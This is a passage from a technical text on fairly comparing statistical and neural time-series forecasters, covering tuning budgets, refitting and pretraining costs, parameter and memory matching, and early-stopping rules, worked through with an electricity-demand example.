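Suppose that five random trials give the transformer validation MASEs of 0.74, 0.77, 0.82, 0.90 and 1.02, and the linear model 0.77, 0.78, 0.78, 0.79 and 0.80. For two trials, the unbiased weights are 4/10, 3/10, 2/10, 1/10 and 0, so the transformer's expected lowest error is

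$$\frac{4(0.74)+3(0.77)+2(0.82)+1(0.90)}{10}=0.781$$

The two formulas give:

| Trials | Transformer, with replacement | Linear model, with replacement | Transformer, without replacement | Linear model, without replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.784 | 0.850 | 0.784 |
| 2 | 0.795 | 0.778 | 0.781 | 0.777 |
| 3 | 0.772 | 0.776 | 0.757 | 0.774 |
| 5 | 0.755 | 0.773 | 0.740 | 0.770 |

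The linear model is better for someone with time for one or two trials, and the transformer is better for someone with time for three or more. Reporting only the best of five trials, 0.74 against 0.77, would hide this. The bias is also larger for the transformer because its trials vary more, and this bias can reverse a ranking. In simulations based on real text-classification results, Tang and colleagues found that with 25 trials the biased formula wrongly ranked a perceptron above an LSTM for budgets of 20 to 25 trials.

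Dodge and colleagues found a similar crossover in real results. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional network on a text-classification task. Logistic regression had the better expected score with fewer than ten trials, and the network did with more.

To compare models by time, Dodge and colleagues multiply the number of trials by the average length of a run. In the electricity example, the linear model finishes all five trials in ten minutes and reaches an expected error of 0.770. The transformer's expected error is still 0.781 after four hours and drops below the linear model's only after six, with its third trial. Dodge and colleagues call the conversion from trials to GPU-hours or rental cost straightforward in most cases, which is true if the models run on the same kind of machine, but ARIMA and a transformer usually don't.

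They also used such curves to estimate how much tuning went into published results. They concluded that one result would have taken about 18 GPU-days, a figure its paper had not reported.

The method assumes random search, so it does not apply directly to adaptive search, where the trials depend on each other. An analyst using adaptive search would have to repeat the whole search several times and average the best error so far across the repeats. The curve cannot extend beyond the number of trials run, and it becomes unreliable near that number. When Tang and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals by resampling 50 trials, the intervals for a budget of 20 trials contained the true value only about 70% of the time. The curve also describes validation errors, which make the chosen settings look more accurate than they are, so the analyst still has to report the selected model's test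 error.

For the best-use question, each model's curve shows whether its tuning budget was large enough. If the transformer's expected error is still falling at the last trial, tuning may have stopped too early. If both curves are flat by then, more random trials over the same settings are unlikely to change the result.

### Refitting during the test period

So far, each model has been fitted once per trial. In a rolling-origin test, the analyst can also refit at every new origin. For ARIMA, this turns 3.3 processor-hours into 3.3 × 146 = 487. With the invented prices from above and two hours per training run for the transformer, the costs over the test period are:

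| Refitting | ARIMA, processor-hours | ARIMA, cost | Transformer, GPU-hours | Transformer, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.3 | €0.13 | 2 | €4 |
| Weekly (21 times) | 70 | €2.80 | 42 | €84 |
| Daily (146 times) | 487 | €19 | 292 | €584 |

An analyst could truthfully report either model as the cheaper one, depending on how often each is retrained. ARIMA costs about a thirtieth as much as the transformer on any shared schedule, but nearly five times as much (€19 against €4) if the analyst refits ARIMA daily and trains the transformer only once.

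Unequal schedules affect accuracy too. On the last test day, an ARIMA refitted daily has been fitted to 729 days of data, while a transformer trained once has been trained on 511. Both models receive the latest demand as input, but if a factory has changed a district's daily pattern, only ARIMA's coefficients can be updated to reflect it. The analyst can refit both models weekly, or report ARIMA twice, once with daily refitting and once with fixed coefficients. If the two ARIMA scores are close, refitting did not determine which model scored better. Keeping the coefficients fixed is also much faster, because the software only has to apply the existing equation to new observations.

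Tuning adds to these totals. If each of the 24 ARIMA candidates takes 40 seconds per district, they need 80 processor-hours, which cost €3.20. The transformer's 24 candidates need 48 GPU-hours, which cost €96. Both amounts are tiny compared with the extra €15,000 a year assumed earlier for running and maintaining the transformer, most of which would have to be staff time. For a company of this size, staff time therefore matters more than computing time.

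### Charging for pretraining

Much of a pretrained forecaster's computing is done before it sees a new dataset. ForecastPFN needs about 0.2 seconds to forecast a new dataset, but its pretraining took 30 hours on one GPU. Dooley and colleagues did not count this pretraining toward the time limits of 1 to 120 seconds, although it took 900 times as long as the longest limit.

One way to charge for this is to spread it over all the datasets that use the model:

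$$\text{cost per dataset}=\frac{P}{D}+u$$

where $P$ is the pretraining time, $D$ the number of datasets and $u$ the time to forecast one of them. With 1,000 datasets, each pays for 108 seconds of pretraining, about the longest limit in the study. To bring the share down to one second, 108,000 datasets would have to use the model. That is plausible for a popular free model but not for one that a company trains for its own use. Nobody knows $D$ when a model comes out, so it is best to report $P$ and $u$ separately and let readers choose their own $D$.

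If a company pays the developer for each forecast, the price may already include a share of $P$. A company that does the pretraining itself should count all of $P$. A company that downloads a finished model can leave $P$ out, but a study of learning efficiency must include it.

In a study by Sprangers and colleagues, the pretrained network trained for 1,000 steps on artificial series and then 300 on real ones, while the same network without pretraining trained only for the 300 steps on real series. On hourly data, the pretrained network's error was 9–21% lower once the artificial series contained daily cycles. But training the network without pretraining for 1,000 steps instead of 300 also cut the error by 16–23% when each series had at least 144 observations. On those data, much of the apparent benefit of pretraining could have come from training longer. On quarterly data, extra steps without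 pretraining brought no comparable gain, so the 13% improvement there is better evidence for pretraining itself.

It is less clear whether to count the work that led up to the final pretraining run. Dooley and colleagues estimate that their whole project used 500 GPU-hours, mostly to design the network and the artificial data. In a study of learning efficiency, these hours resemble tuning trials, which must be counted for a neural forecaster, but they also resemble the decades of research behind automatic ARIMA, which is never counted. A workable rule is to count the runs that someone would have to repeat to rebuild the model from its published description, here 30 hours, and to report the other 470 separately.

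## Matching memory and model size

A limit on computing time does not control how large a model is, so some researchers match models by size instead. "Size" and "memory" can mean four different things:

- Stored parameters are the numbers the analyst has to save in order to forecast again later.
- Peak memory in training is the most device memory the model occupies during fitting.
- Peak memory in forecasting is the most it occupies while producing forecasts, which is usually far less.
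- The amount of past data read is the lookback window for a network and the whole chosen history for ETS or ARIMA.

A model's input length and training memory can increase a lot while its parameter count barely changes. If a power company's transformer takes four weeks of data as input instead of two, it needs much more memory in training, but its parameter count rises by only about 3%.

### Counting parameters across families

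Take an additive ETS model with a 24-hour season and an undamped trend, meaning one that continues in a straight line. It has three smoothing parameters, a starting level, a starting trend and 24 starting seasonal values. The seasonal values must sum to zero, so only 23 of them are free, and the total is 28. With a lookback of one week instead of the two weeks used earlier, the linear model needs 168 weights and a constant for each of its 24 forecasts, or 4,056 parameters. At four bytes per number, the three models compare as follows:

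| | ETS | Linear model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters per district | 28 | 4,056 | none of its own |
| Parameters for 300 districts | 8,400 | 1,216,800 | 2,000,000 |
| Storage | 34 kilobytes | 4.9 megabytes | 8 megabytes |
| Past hours read | whole history | 168 | 336 |

The transformer has 1.6 times as many parameters as the 300 linear models combined. But a forecast for one district uses only that district's 4,056 linear weights, while the transformer uses all 2 million of its parameters, or 493 times as many. Both ratios are correct, but the first depends on the number of districts. With 3,000 districts, the linear models would have 12 million parameters in total and the transformer would still have 2 million. With the two-week lookback, even 300 linear models have 2.4 million parameters, more than the transformer.

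Forcing parameter counts to be equal produces impractical models. Dividing two million parameters among 300 districts gives each district 6,667. ETS cannot use that many, and an autoregression with that many lags would have fewer than two observations per coefficient. Shrinking a transformer to 8,400 parameters would leave it with a single layer and about 15 numbers to represent each day of input.

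Parameters also differ in how much they affect a forecast. Most of the ETS parameters are starting values, which soon stop mattering. In simple exponential smoothing with $\alpha = 0.3$, the starting level has a weight of 0.02% after 24 hours. In a ridge regression, the penalty holds back many of the weights. Statisticians therefore calculate an effective number of parameters, which for each forecast hour (leaving out the constant) is

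$$\sum_{j=1}^{168}\frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2+\lambda}$$

where $s_j^2$ measures how much the inputs vary in the $j$-th of 168 independent directions and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. Without a penalty the sum is 168. Demand in neighbouring hours is so similar that many directions have hardly any variation, and even a modest penalty almost removes them from the sum. No equally simple formula exists for a transformer stopped partway through training.

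*MONSTER* (2025), a benchmark for classifying time series, lists parameter counts for all its methods but notes that the counts for non-neural methods are not directly comparable with the networks' trainable parameters. The same applies to forecasting, where parameter counts are useful for describing a statistical baseline and a network but should not be equalised between them.

### Counting parameters among networks

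Matching model size makes more sense between two neural networks, if the parameter counts are right. Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026), in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, counted the parameters of small forecasting models from their code and compared the results with published figures. For FITS, the linear model that works with frequencies, one paper reported 462 parameters on a standard electricity dataset and another reported 133,600, a 289-fold difference. The papers' different forecast horizons explain less than a factor of two. Other possible causes are the frequency cutoff, separate weights for each series, and whether a complex number counts as one parameter or two. It is unclear from the papers which applies.

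Parameter counts also change with the task, so two networks that are similar in size at one setting can differ greatly at another. In a widely used software library, PatchTST has 6.9 million parameters and iTransformer has 6.4 million when they forecast 96 steps from 96. When they forecast 720 steps from 720, PatchTST has 39.5 million and iTransformer has 7.0 million, an almost sixfold difference. *QuitoBench* (2026) deals with this by giving a range of sizes for each network it trains and a single size for each pretrained forecaster.

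*Efficient Deep Learning for Short-Term Solar Irradiance Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compares ten networks designed, for fairness, to have a comparable number of parameters, but the counts range from 82,273 to 425,793. The largest network, a multilayer perceptron, trained fastest, in 29 minutes, while the smallest took 48. Even models with nearly equal parameter counts can require very different amounts of computation. Ait Yahia and colleagues cite measurements in which TimeMixer had 5.58 million parameters and iTransformer 5.47 million, but TimeMixer needed 17 times as many multiplications.

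A low weight count does not necessarily make a model weak either; it depends on whether the restriction that reduces the count suits the data. Ait Yahia and colleagues fitted a linear model that forecasts each hour of the day over the next 30 days, using weighted sums of the values at that same hour over the last 30 days. It uses the same 30 × 30 = 900 weights for every hour, while the unrestricted linear model has 518,400 weights. On hourly data from electrical transformers, the small model had a mean squared error of 0.426 and the large one 0.434. On 15-minute data with a 96-step horizon, a similar restriction raised the error from 0.162 to 0.198.

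For the power company, this model would need only seven weights, one for each day of the past week. Like the unrestricted linear model, it could still reproduce the weekly seasonal naive forecast.

### Where training memory goes

Adam, the usual training algorithm for transformers, stores four numbers for each weight: its value, its gradient (how the loss changes with that weight), and running averages of the gradient and of its square. At four bytes each, that is 16 bytes per weight, or 32 megabytes for the 2 million weights.

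Training also has to store activations, the intermediate results of a forecast, because the algorithm needs them to calculate the gradients. Their memory is roughly

$$4 \times 16 \times b \times n \times l \times d \ \text{bytes}$$

where $b$ is the number of windows in a batch, $n$ the number of segments in each window, $l$ the number of layers and $d$ the width, meaning how many numbers represent a segment. The 4 is bytes per number, and the 16 is a rough figure for how many results a transformer layer keeps per unit of width. Four layers of width 200 give about 2 million weights. With 14 one-day segments and batches of 256 windows, the activations take 184 megabytes, nearly six times as much as everything Adam stores. Doubling the batch or the lookback doubles this figure and leaves the 32 megabytes almost unchanged.

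Shorter segments need much more memory. If each segment were one hour long, a window would have 336 segments and the activations would take 4.4 gigabytes. Attention also compares every segment with every other, so software that stores all these comparisons uses memory that grows with the square of $n$. With eight sets of comparisons per layer and two stored numbers per comparison, this adds 7.4 gigabytes.

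Measurements of real networks show the same imbalance. In figures that Ait Yahia and colleagues cite, PatchTST needed 18 gigabytes to train on the electricity dataset with a batch size of 12. At 16 bytes each, its 8.69 million parameters account for less than 1% of that. PatchTST treats each of the dataset's 321 series as a separate input, so a batch of 12 contains 3,852 windows. TimeBase, a linear model with 396 parameters, still needed 89 megabytes.

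Activations do not always use most of the memory. *Patch-based Memory Gate Model in Time Series Foundation Model* (2025) reports peak training memory of 7.67 gigabytes with 8 input segments and 9.96 gigabytes with 64. If memory grows linearly with input length, about 7.3 gigabytes do not depend on it. Such a large fixed amount is typical of a large pretrained model with short windows.

How fast a model's memory use grows with the lookback depends on its design. In *Time-TK* (2026), PatchTST's memory use rose steeply with longer inputs, while iTransformer's was high but nearly constant. iTransformer turns the whole window of each series into a single segment, so its memory use depends mainly on the number of series. In *Sequential Reservoir Computing for Efficient High-Dimensional Spatiotemporal Forecasting* (2026), an LSTM's memory use grew much faster than a plain recurrent network's, and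 both had their lowest validation error with 50 past steps. A memory limit could therefore force the LSTM to use fewer than 50 steps while the plain network still had enough memory for all 50.

Statistical models also need more working memory than their parameter counts suggest. A seasonal ARIMA with a period of 168 may have only five coefficients, but the usual fitting method, a Kalman filter, tracks at least 169 quantities and how each pair varies together. This requires storing at least 28,561 numbers, which still take up only a fraction of a megabyte.

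#### Memory in forecasting

Forecasting needs no gradients, and the software can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them. The transformer needs its 8 megabytes of weights and at most about 54 megabytes of activations to forecast all 300 districts at once. If it forecasts one district at a time, the activations take less than a megabyte. ETS can forecast from its current level, trend and seasonal values, so the device does not need to store the history.

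File size is only a rough guide to a pretrained forecaster's memory use. *Towards Reliable Zero-Shot Crowd Forecasting* (2026) measured the memory use of two models that forecast pedestrian numbers. Loading TimesFM added about 887 megabytes and loading Chronos-2 added 444–478 megabytes, close to their file sizes of 925 and 478 megabytes. But Chronos-2 then needed much more additional memory than TimesFM for its first forecast. Measuring memory only after loading, or only once the models were running steadily, would have missed this peak.

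### What a memory limit changes

Suppose the analyst has only 100 megabytes for training, not counting what the software itself needs. Adam uses 32 megabytes, leaving 68, enough for 94 two-week windows or 47 four-week windows. ETS and the linear model fit easily, so the limit affects only the transformer.

The simplest way to reduce memory use is to use a smaller batch, but this changes the training. With 32 windows instead of 256, the random error in each gradient is about 2.8 times as large, and the best learning rate is usually lower. One epoch takes about 111,600 steps instead of 13,950, so under a fixed number of steps the network sees an eighth as many windows. Batch size can also affect the test, because some programs discard the last incomplete batch of test windows. Changing the batch size then changes which forecasts count, as Qiu, Hu and colleagues showed in *TFB* (2024).

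A second response is to shorten the lookback, which takes away a setting that the analyst should be tuning.

The third is to drop some of the series, or channels, that a network reads together. This hurts most if the network was designed to learn from links between series. Researchers sometimes replace part of the model instead. The 2025 paper *Teaching Time Series to See and Speak* introduces a method that turns each series into a picture. Doing this for about 800 series at once could exceed the available memory, so on the traffic and electricity datasets the researchers switched to numerical inputs and removed part of the loss function. The paper's results under one model name therefore come from two different models.

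#### Paying with time instead

Two techniques let a network train in less memory without changing what it learns. Gradient accumulation splits a batch into smaller groups, adds up their gradients, and updates the weights only after the last group. With eight groups of 32 windows, the transformer needs 23 megabytes for activations instead of 184, which brings its total memory to 55 megabytes. The update is the same as for the full batch, apart from rounding, unless the network uses batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the mean and standard deviation of the windows processed together. Accumulation doesn't help if a single window is too large to fit in memory.

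Activation checkpointing keeps only the input to each layer and recalculates the other activations when they are needed for the gradients. It is unrelated to the saved checkpoints of a network. For the full batch of 256, this method reduces the transformer's activations to about 57 megabytes. It requires a second forward calculation, so each weight needs eight operations per example instead of six.

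Both techniques therefore save memory but take more time. Under the 900-second rule that Albini and colleagues used, a third more arithmetic per step would cut the transformer's 18,000 steps to about 13,500. A memory limit is fair if each network can use these techniques and keep its tuned batch size and lookback, and if the analyst reports the extra time. If the comparison limits both memory and time, the analyst should say so, because a network that fits under either limit alone may not do well under both.

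### Networks away from their tuned size

A researcher may match two networks' parameter counts instead of limiting memory, by shrinking or enlarging one of them. The resized network then often trains with settings chosen for a different size. Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) note in *Toto 2.0* that the best learning rate can change tenfold with a network's width. A network resized without retuning can therefore do worse in the comparison because its updates are too large or too small.

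Toto 2.0 is a family of five pretrained forecasters from the software company Datadog, with between 4 million and 2.5 billion parameters. Khwaja and colleagues tuned a 10-million-parameter version and used a scaling method, u-μP, that adjusts the starting weights and update sizes so that the same settings work at every width. Accuracy improved with each increase in model size. In competing families, larger versions were sometimes less accurate, which may partly reflect poor tuning. Toto's improvement is not due to size alone, however, because the three largest models trained on 48% more data than the two smallest.

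Without such a scaling method, the analyst can at least search for a new learning rate at each size. The resized model also needs a sensible balance of depth and width, because eight narrow layers can behave very differently from one wide layer with the same number of weights.

### Total and active parameters

Some recent forecasting models have two parameter counts. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each segment of input. The total count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters that process a given segment.

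About 1.28 million of the transformer's 2 million weights are in its feed-forward parts, which process each segment separately. Suppose that the analyst replaces each of these parts with eight experts of the same size, of which two are active. With 0.72 million weights outside the experts, the counts are

$$\text{total} = 0.72 + 8(1.28) = 10.96 \text{ million} \qquad \text{active} = 0.72 + 2(1.28) = 3.28 \text{ million}$$

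The arithmetic per segment depends on the number of active parameters and grows by about 64%. Memory depends on the total number of parameters, because different segments use different experts and the device normally has to hold all of them. Adam would need 175 megabytes of memory instead of 32.

A model's total and active parameter counts can differ widely. According to Khwaja and colleagues, Timer-S1 has 8.3 billion parameters, of which 750 million are active. At two bytes per weight, it takes 16.6 gigabytes to store, while an ordinary model with 750 million parameters takes 1.5 gigabytes. Researchers do not agree on which count to report. *Dynamical Parameters* (2026) lists the total for Time-MoE, a model with two active experts per segment, whereas Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, count active parameters. The active count is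 the better guide when comparing computation, and the total is the better guide when comparing memory.

Model size is similarly ambiguous when a forecaster contains a language model whose weights stay fixed. Counting only the trainable parameters would greatly understate the model's size, because the device must also hold the fixed weights. *One-for-All* (2026) reports the trainable parameters, their share of all parameters and the memory needed to save the trained model.

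### Plotting error against size

A better approach than matching at one size is to run each method at several sizes and plot the error against parameters or peak memory. Take the invented MASE scores from the architecture example, all with the two-week lookback, and add two more sizes of transformer:

| Model | Stored parameters | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | 8,088 | 0.76 |
| Small transformer | 130,000 | 0.77 |
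| Transformer | 2,000,000 | 0.74 |
| Local linear | 2,426,400 | 0.80 |
| Large transformer | 8,000,000 | 0.74 |

Only the global linear model and the 2-million-parameter transformer are worth considering, because for every other model in the table, a smaller one is at least as accurate. These two form the Pareto front. Testing only the small transformer would have suggested that attention is useless here. If only the large one had been tested, the improvement would have seemed to require a model four times as large as it does.

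Developers of pretrained forecasters already publish such plots. *Timestral* (2026), from Mistral, covers models with 5, 28, 123 and 209 million parameters on three benchmarks, and all four are on the front. The 123-million-parameter model beats every other developer's model in the plots, including some with billions of parameters. Since the families differ in training data as well as design, the plots help someone choose a model but do not show why one family is ahead, though size alone is clearly not the reason. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) likewise found that larger models within a family were usually but not always more accurate, and that newer models often beat older ones with more parameters.

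The benefit of size also depends on how much history the models read. Dai and colleagues fitted an equation to the errors of 21 pretrained forecasters on 23 forecasting tasks. In it, multiplying the parameter count $N$ by ten multiplies the error by

$$e^{-0.001846\,\ln(10)\,\ln(L)}$$

where $L$ is the number of past values. The reduction is 3.2% with 2,048 past values and 3.8% with 8,192. These are averages, and the equation's predictions for individual combinations of size, history and horizon miss by about 10%, so it can't predict whether a larger model will help on one company's data. But a test with short histories would slightly understate what larger models can do.

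Plots are most useful when the most accurate model leads only narrowly. In *Investigating Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Foundation Models*, Potosnak, Challu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple waves and tested them on series that combine several. Transformers that read the input in segments did best, but perceptron-based networks came close with 86% fewer trainable parameters and 97% fewer operations. A ranking by error alone would not show these savings. *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?* (2026) presents the same kind of trade-off differently, by reporting how much time and peak memory a method saves if the user accepts up to 10% more error.

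Every extra size needs its own tuning, so a full curve can take a lot of computation. If the analyst can run only one size per model, it is better to run each at its tuned size and report the differences. *Horizon-specific Expert Fusion for Photovoltaic Power Forecasting* (2026) does this for three networks with 2.27, 3.51 and 6.90 million parameters, and states that their computing budgets are not matched.

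### When one matched size is right

When testing a single component, the analyst should compare models of equal size. Removing attention from the transformer also removes about 640,000 weights, so a higher error could come from losing attention or from having a smaller network. The analyst can separate the two explanations by widening the remaining layers until the total is back at 2 million weights, provided that they also retune the learning rate.

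*Kairos* (2025) compares its new model with a plain transformer. Both have 53 million parameters and were trained on the same data, for the same number of steps and with the same optimiser settings. After scaling by a benchmark forecast, the new model's MASE was 0.738 and the transformer's was 0.797. Identical optimiser settings can still bias such a comparison, because they may suit one design better.

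Even in a component test, testing a second model size can change the conclusion. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (Hartl, Zólyomi et al., 2026) compared three alternatives to attention at five sizes from 1 to 80 million parameters, with the same data, optimiser and output layer. At 10 million, a network built on xLSTM, a modern version of the LSTM, had a MASE of 0.733, and the next best, Mamba-2, had 0.767. At 80 million, the two were about equal. The training recipe may have favoured xLSTM because it came from an earlier xLSTM forecaster. Several of the researchers work at NXAI, which developed that forecaster.

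The other case is a device with fixed memory. Suppose the power company wants to run forecasts on small substation computers that each have 4 megabytes of free memory. Every model has to fit into 4 megabytes while forecasting, but none has to use all of it, and training can happen elsewhere. One district's ETS or linear model fits easily. The transformer's weights take 8 megabytes at four bytes each but only 2 at one byte, so the analyst should test the compressed version and measure any loss of accuracy before ruling the transformer out.

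## Setting the early-stopping rule

Time and memory limits cap how much a network can train, but early stopping often ends a run before it reaches them. The stopping rule therefore determines which version of the network enters the comparison. ETS and ARIMA don't need a stopping rule, so mistakes in setting it affect only the neural models.

### The algorithm and its settings

The usual procedure has six steps:

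1. Start from random weights, with a counter at zero.
2. Train for a fixed number of steps, the checking interval.
3. Calculate the chosen error measure on the validation period.
4. If the error is the lowest so far, save the weights as a checkpoint.
5. If the error is lower than at the last reset of the counter by more than a set amount, the minimum improvement, set the counter back to zero. Otherwise add one to it. (The first check counts as a reset.)
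6. Stop when the counter reaches the patience or the network reaches its maximum number of steps, and load the saved checkpoint. Otherwise go back to step 2.

For the power company's transformer, the settings could be:

| Setting | Value | Effect of a poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Measure watched | average MASE over the 300 districts | the kept checkpoint is good at something the comparison does not report |
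| Checking interval | 1,000 steps | long intervals skip the best point, short ones waste time |
| Patience | 10 checks | with too little, a temporary rise ends the run |
| Minimum improvement | 0.01% of the error at the last reset | if it is too large, slow progress counts as none |
| Maximum steps | 144,000 (two hours) | a low limit cuts off slow learners |
| Checkpoint kept | lowest validation error | the final weights include training after the best point |

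Each check requires all 21,900 validation forecasts, or 86 batches of 256. Forecasting a batch takes about a third of the arithmetic of a training step, so checking every 1,000 steps adds about 3% to the computation.

Take a run with eight checks and no minimum improvement:

| Check | Validation error | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.470 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.450 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.460 | 1 |
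| 5 | 0.455 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.452 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.444 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.431 | 0 |

With a patience of 3, training stops at the sixth check and the analyst keeps the checkpoint with an error of 0.450. The error had been falling again since the fifth check, but the rule compares each value only with the lowest so far. With a patience of 5, training continues and the error reaches 0.431, which is 4% lower.

Requiring a minimum improvement to reset the counter makes the rule stricter. Suppose the minimum is 0.01 and the patience is 4. The seventh check gives 0.444, only 0.006 below 0.450, so the counter rises to 4 and training stops. The procedure above still keeps the checkpoint with 0.444 because it saves every new low. Some programs save only when the counter resets, so they would return the checkpoint with 0.450.

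An improvement of 0.01 is large for a MASE of 0.45 but negligible for a squared error in the thousands. *Neural networks for nonlinear regression with serially correlated disturbances* (2026) avoids this problem by setting the minimum improvement to a fixed fraction of the validation loss measured after 50 training iterations. Changing the units of the data therefore has almost no effect on when training stops.

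#### How much patience is worth

Temporary rises like the one in the example are common. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* shows a real validation curve with 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The lowest point came at epoch 205. Stopping soon after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, would have missed a 1.1% improvement.

Instead of counting checks, a rule can measure how far the error has risen. One of Prechelt's rules stops training when the percentage

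$$100\left(\frac{E_t}{\min_{s\le t}E_s}-1\right)$$

exceeds a threshold, where $E_t$ is the validation error at check $t$. In the example, it reaches 2.2% at the fourth check and never goes higher. A threshold of 2% would end the run there, while a threshold of 3% would let it continue to 0.431.

Prechelt compared 14 stopping criteria on 1,296 training runs of small networks. Slower criteria lowered the error by about 4% on average but took about four times as long. In about 60% of runs, the fastest criteria found the lowest validation error that any of the 14 reached, and the slowest did so in about 80%. Most of the tasks were classification, and Prechelt split the examples at random instead of by date, so the 4% is not a good estimate of the gain to expect in forecasting.

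Patience can also affect which stopping method looks best. *ScoreStop* (2026) introduces a rule that applies a statistical test to the training gradients. On tabular data, it was competitive with validation-loss rules that used low patience but mostly did worse than those that used high patience. Testing a new stopping rule only against a patience of two or three could easily make it look better than it is.

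### One patience for different networks

Giving every network the same patience favours networks that learn quickly. Suppose the minimum improvement is 0.005 and the patience is three checks. One network's error falls by 0.010 at every check, so its training continues. Another's falls by 0.001 at every check, so after three checks it has improved by only 0.003 and the rule stops its training, even though its error was still falling. If both networks would eventually reach the same error, the difference in their results reflects how quickly they learn.

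Training can also stop too soon when the rule doesn't require a minimum improvement. Validation error fluctuates from check to check, and if the fluctuations are larger than the progress between checks, a network that improves slowly can easily go three checks without a new lowest error. This is especially likely with a small learning rate, so small learning rates look worse during tuning than they are.

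One long run per network shows whether the choice of patience matters. The analyst trains each network for the maximum training length, records every validation error and then works out where each patience would have stopped it. Prechelt evaluated all 14 stopping criteria this way, on the same runs. If the networks rank the same with a patience of 5, 10 and 20, the choice is not important. If the ranking changes, the analyst should use the longest patience their computing budget allows. This method only works if the learning rate at each step does not depend on when the run will end.

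#### Epochs and steps

If the analyst counts patience in epochs, its length in steps depends on the amount of data. A patience of three epochs is about 41,850 steps for the transformer trained on all 300 districts, but only 141 for a network trained on one district.

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HopFormer*, state their rule in enough detail to show how much this matters. Their new model first predicts a series from outside information such as the calendar, and then uses a pretrained transformer to forecast what is left. They compared it with ten neural forecasters under one stopping rule. Each network trained for at least ten epochs and stopped after eight epochs without a relative improvement of 0.01% in validation MASE. The program kept the checkpoint with the lowest MASE, even if the improvement was too small to reset the counter. The usual maximum was 100 epochs. With their batch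 size of 32, the number of updates was:

| Dataset | Training windows | Steps per epoch | Patience in steps | Steps in 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic electricity | 1,535 | 48 | 384 | 4,800 |
| Electricity prices | 5,185 | 163 | 1,304 | 16,300 |
| Rossmann shop sales | 24,300 | 760 | 6,080 | 76,000 |
| Synthetic sales | 52,600 | 1,644 | 13,152 | 164,400 |

The patience was 34 times as long on the synthetic sales data as on the synthetic electricity data, so it is not surprising that 100 epochs were sometimes too few on the electricity data. The researchers list five combinations of network and dataset for which they raised the maximum to 300 epochs, four of them on the synthetic electricity data. They did the same for some other networks still improving at the limit.

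Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting budgets as unequal but documented, which is better than stopping slow-learning models early and reporting them as inaccurate. However, they report no result for automatic ARIMA because of unresolved convergence problems, and their only classical result is a seasonal naive forecast on one dataset. The stopping rule is a good example of how to compare networks with each other, but the paper offers little information about how networks compare with statistical methods.

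#### Low patience in the early transformer papers

Very short training used to be normal in long-horizon forecasting. The well-known transformers FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer typically had a limit of ten epochs and a patience of three. *Deep Double Descent for Time Series Forecasting* (Assandri, Heshmati and colleagues, 2023) trained them on nine standard datasets for up to 1,000 epochs and raised the patience to 1,000, or to 200 for FEDformer on three of the datasets.

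In some runs, the validation error fell, rose for a long time and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. On the exchange-rate data, Autoformer's validation error rose from below 1 to above 2 at around epoch 100, then dropped below its earlier minimum. Early stopping with a patience of three would normally have ended such a run while the error was rising.

With longer training, FEDformer improved on about 62.5% of the benchmarks, with an average gain of 6%. The results for the other two networks were less convincing. Measured by mean squared error alone, FEDformer improved on 23 of the 36 combinations of dataset and horizon, Autoformer on 19 and Informer on 17. Autoformer's test error for exchange rates 336 days ahead rose from 0.509 to 1.08. Longer training gives a network more chances to reach a low validation error, but the test error may not fall as well.

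The experiment changed the learning-rate schedule as well as the patience, so some of the gains may come from the learning rate. The original set-up shrank the learning rate after every epoch, while Assandri and colleagues held it constant from the fifth epoch on. If a learning rate halves after every epoch, it is 1/512 of its starting value by the tenth, and the network then hardly changes, whatever the patience. The original scores also came from an earlier paper, so differences between runs could explain some of the smaller changes in score. The study is good evidence that a patience of three can be too low, but it doesn't support training every network for 1,000 epochs.

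### The measure to watch

The analyst can base early stopping on either the loss the network minimises in training or the error measure the comparison will report, as long as it is calculated on the validation period and not the test period. The choice may change which checkpoint is selected, for example if the network trains on the MSE and the comparison reports the MAE.

Some measures sound different but always select the same checkpoint. The MASE of a single series is its MAE divided by a constant from the training data, so both are lowest at the same point. The same is true of the MSE and $R^2$, the share of the variance that a model explains:

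$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{variance of the validation data}}$$

The variance of the validation data is fixed, so choosing the highest $R^2$ or the lowest MSE selects the same checkpoint. The choice between MAE and MASE does matter across 300 districts, because MASE gives more weight to districts where demand is small or steady.

*DeepRed* (2026), which estimates the redshift of galaxies from images, shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of the stopping measure. Using the MAE for both training and stopping worked better than training on the MSE and stopping on $R^2$. Stopping on $R^2$ amounts to stopping on the MSE, so the comparison is between absolute errors throughout and squared errors throughout, and the improvement could come entirely from the training loss.

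#### Ranking checkpoints and ending the run

The obvious reason to base early stopping on the reported measure is that the models will be compared on it. But the stopping measure both ranks the checkpoints and determines how many there will be, and a measure that ranks checkpoints well can still be a poor guide to when training should stop.

Experiments on classifying tables and images have found no stopping measure that is best everywhere. When networks trained to the end and the measure was used only to pick a checkpoint, the measure reported in the results was usually a good choice. It often did worse when it was also used to stop training, especially on tabular data. One likely reason is that accuracy changes in jumps. A network can become steadily more confident in the right answers for many epochs before any answer changes, and by then the patience limit may have been reached.

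This problem should be milder in forecasting, because the MAE and MASE change a little whenever the forecasts do. They can still be noisy if the validation period contains few forecasts. In the HopFormer study, the retail datasets had eight validation origins a week apart, and one dataset had a 48-day horizon. Its forecasts overlap heavily, so one unusual week could affect nearly all of them.

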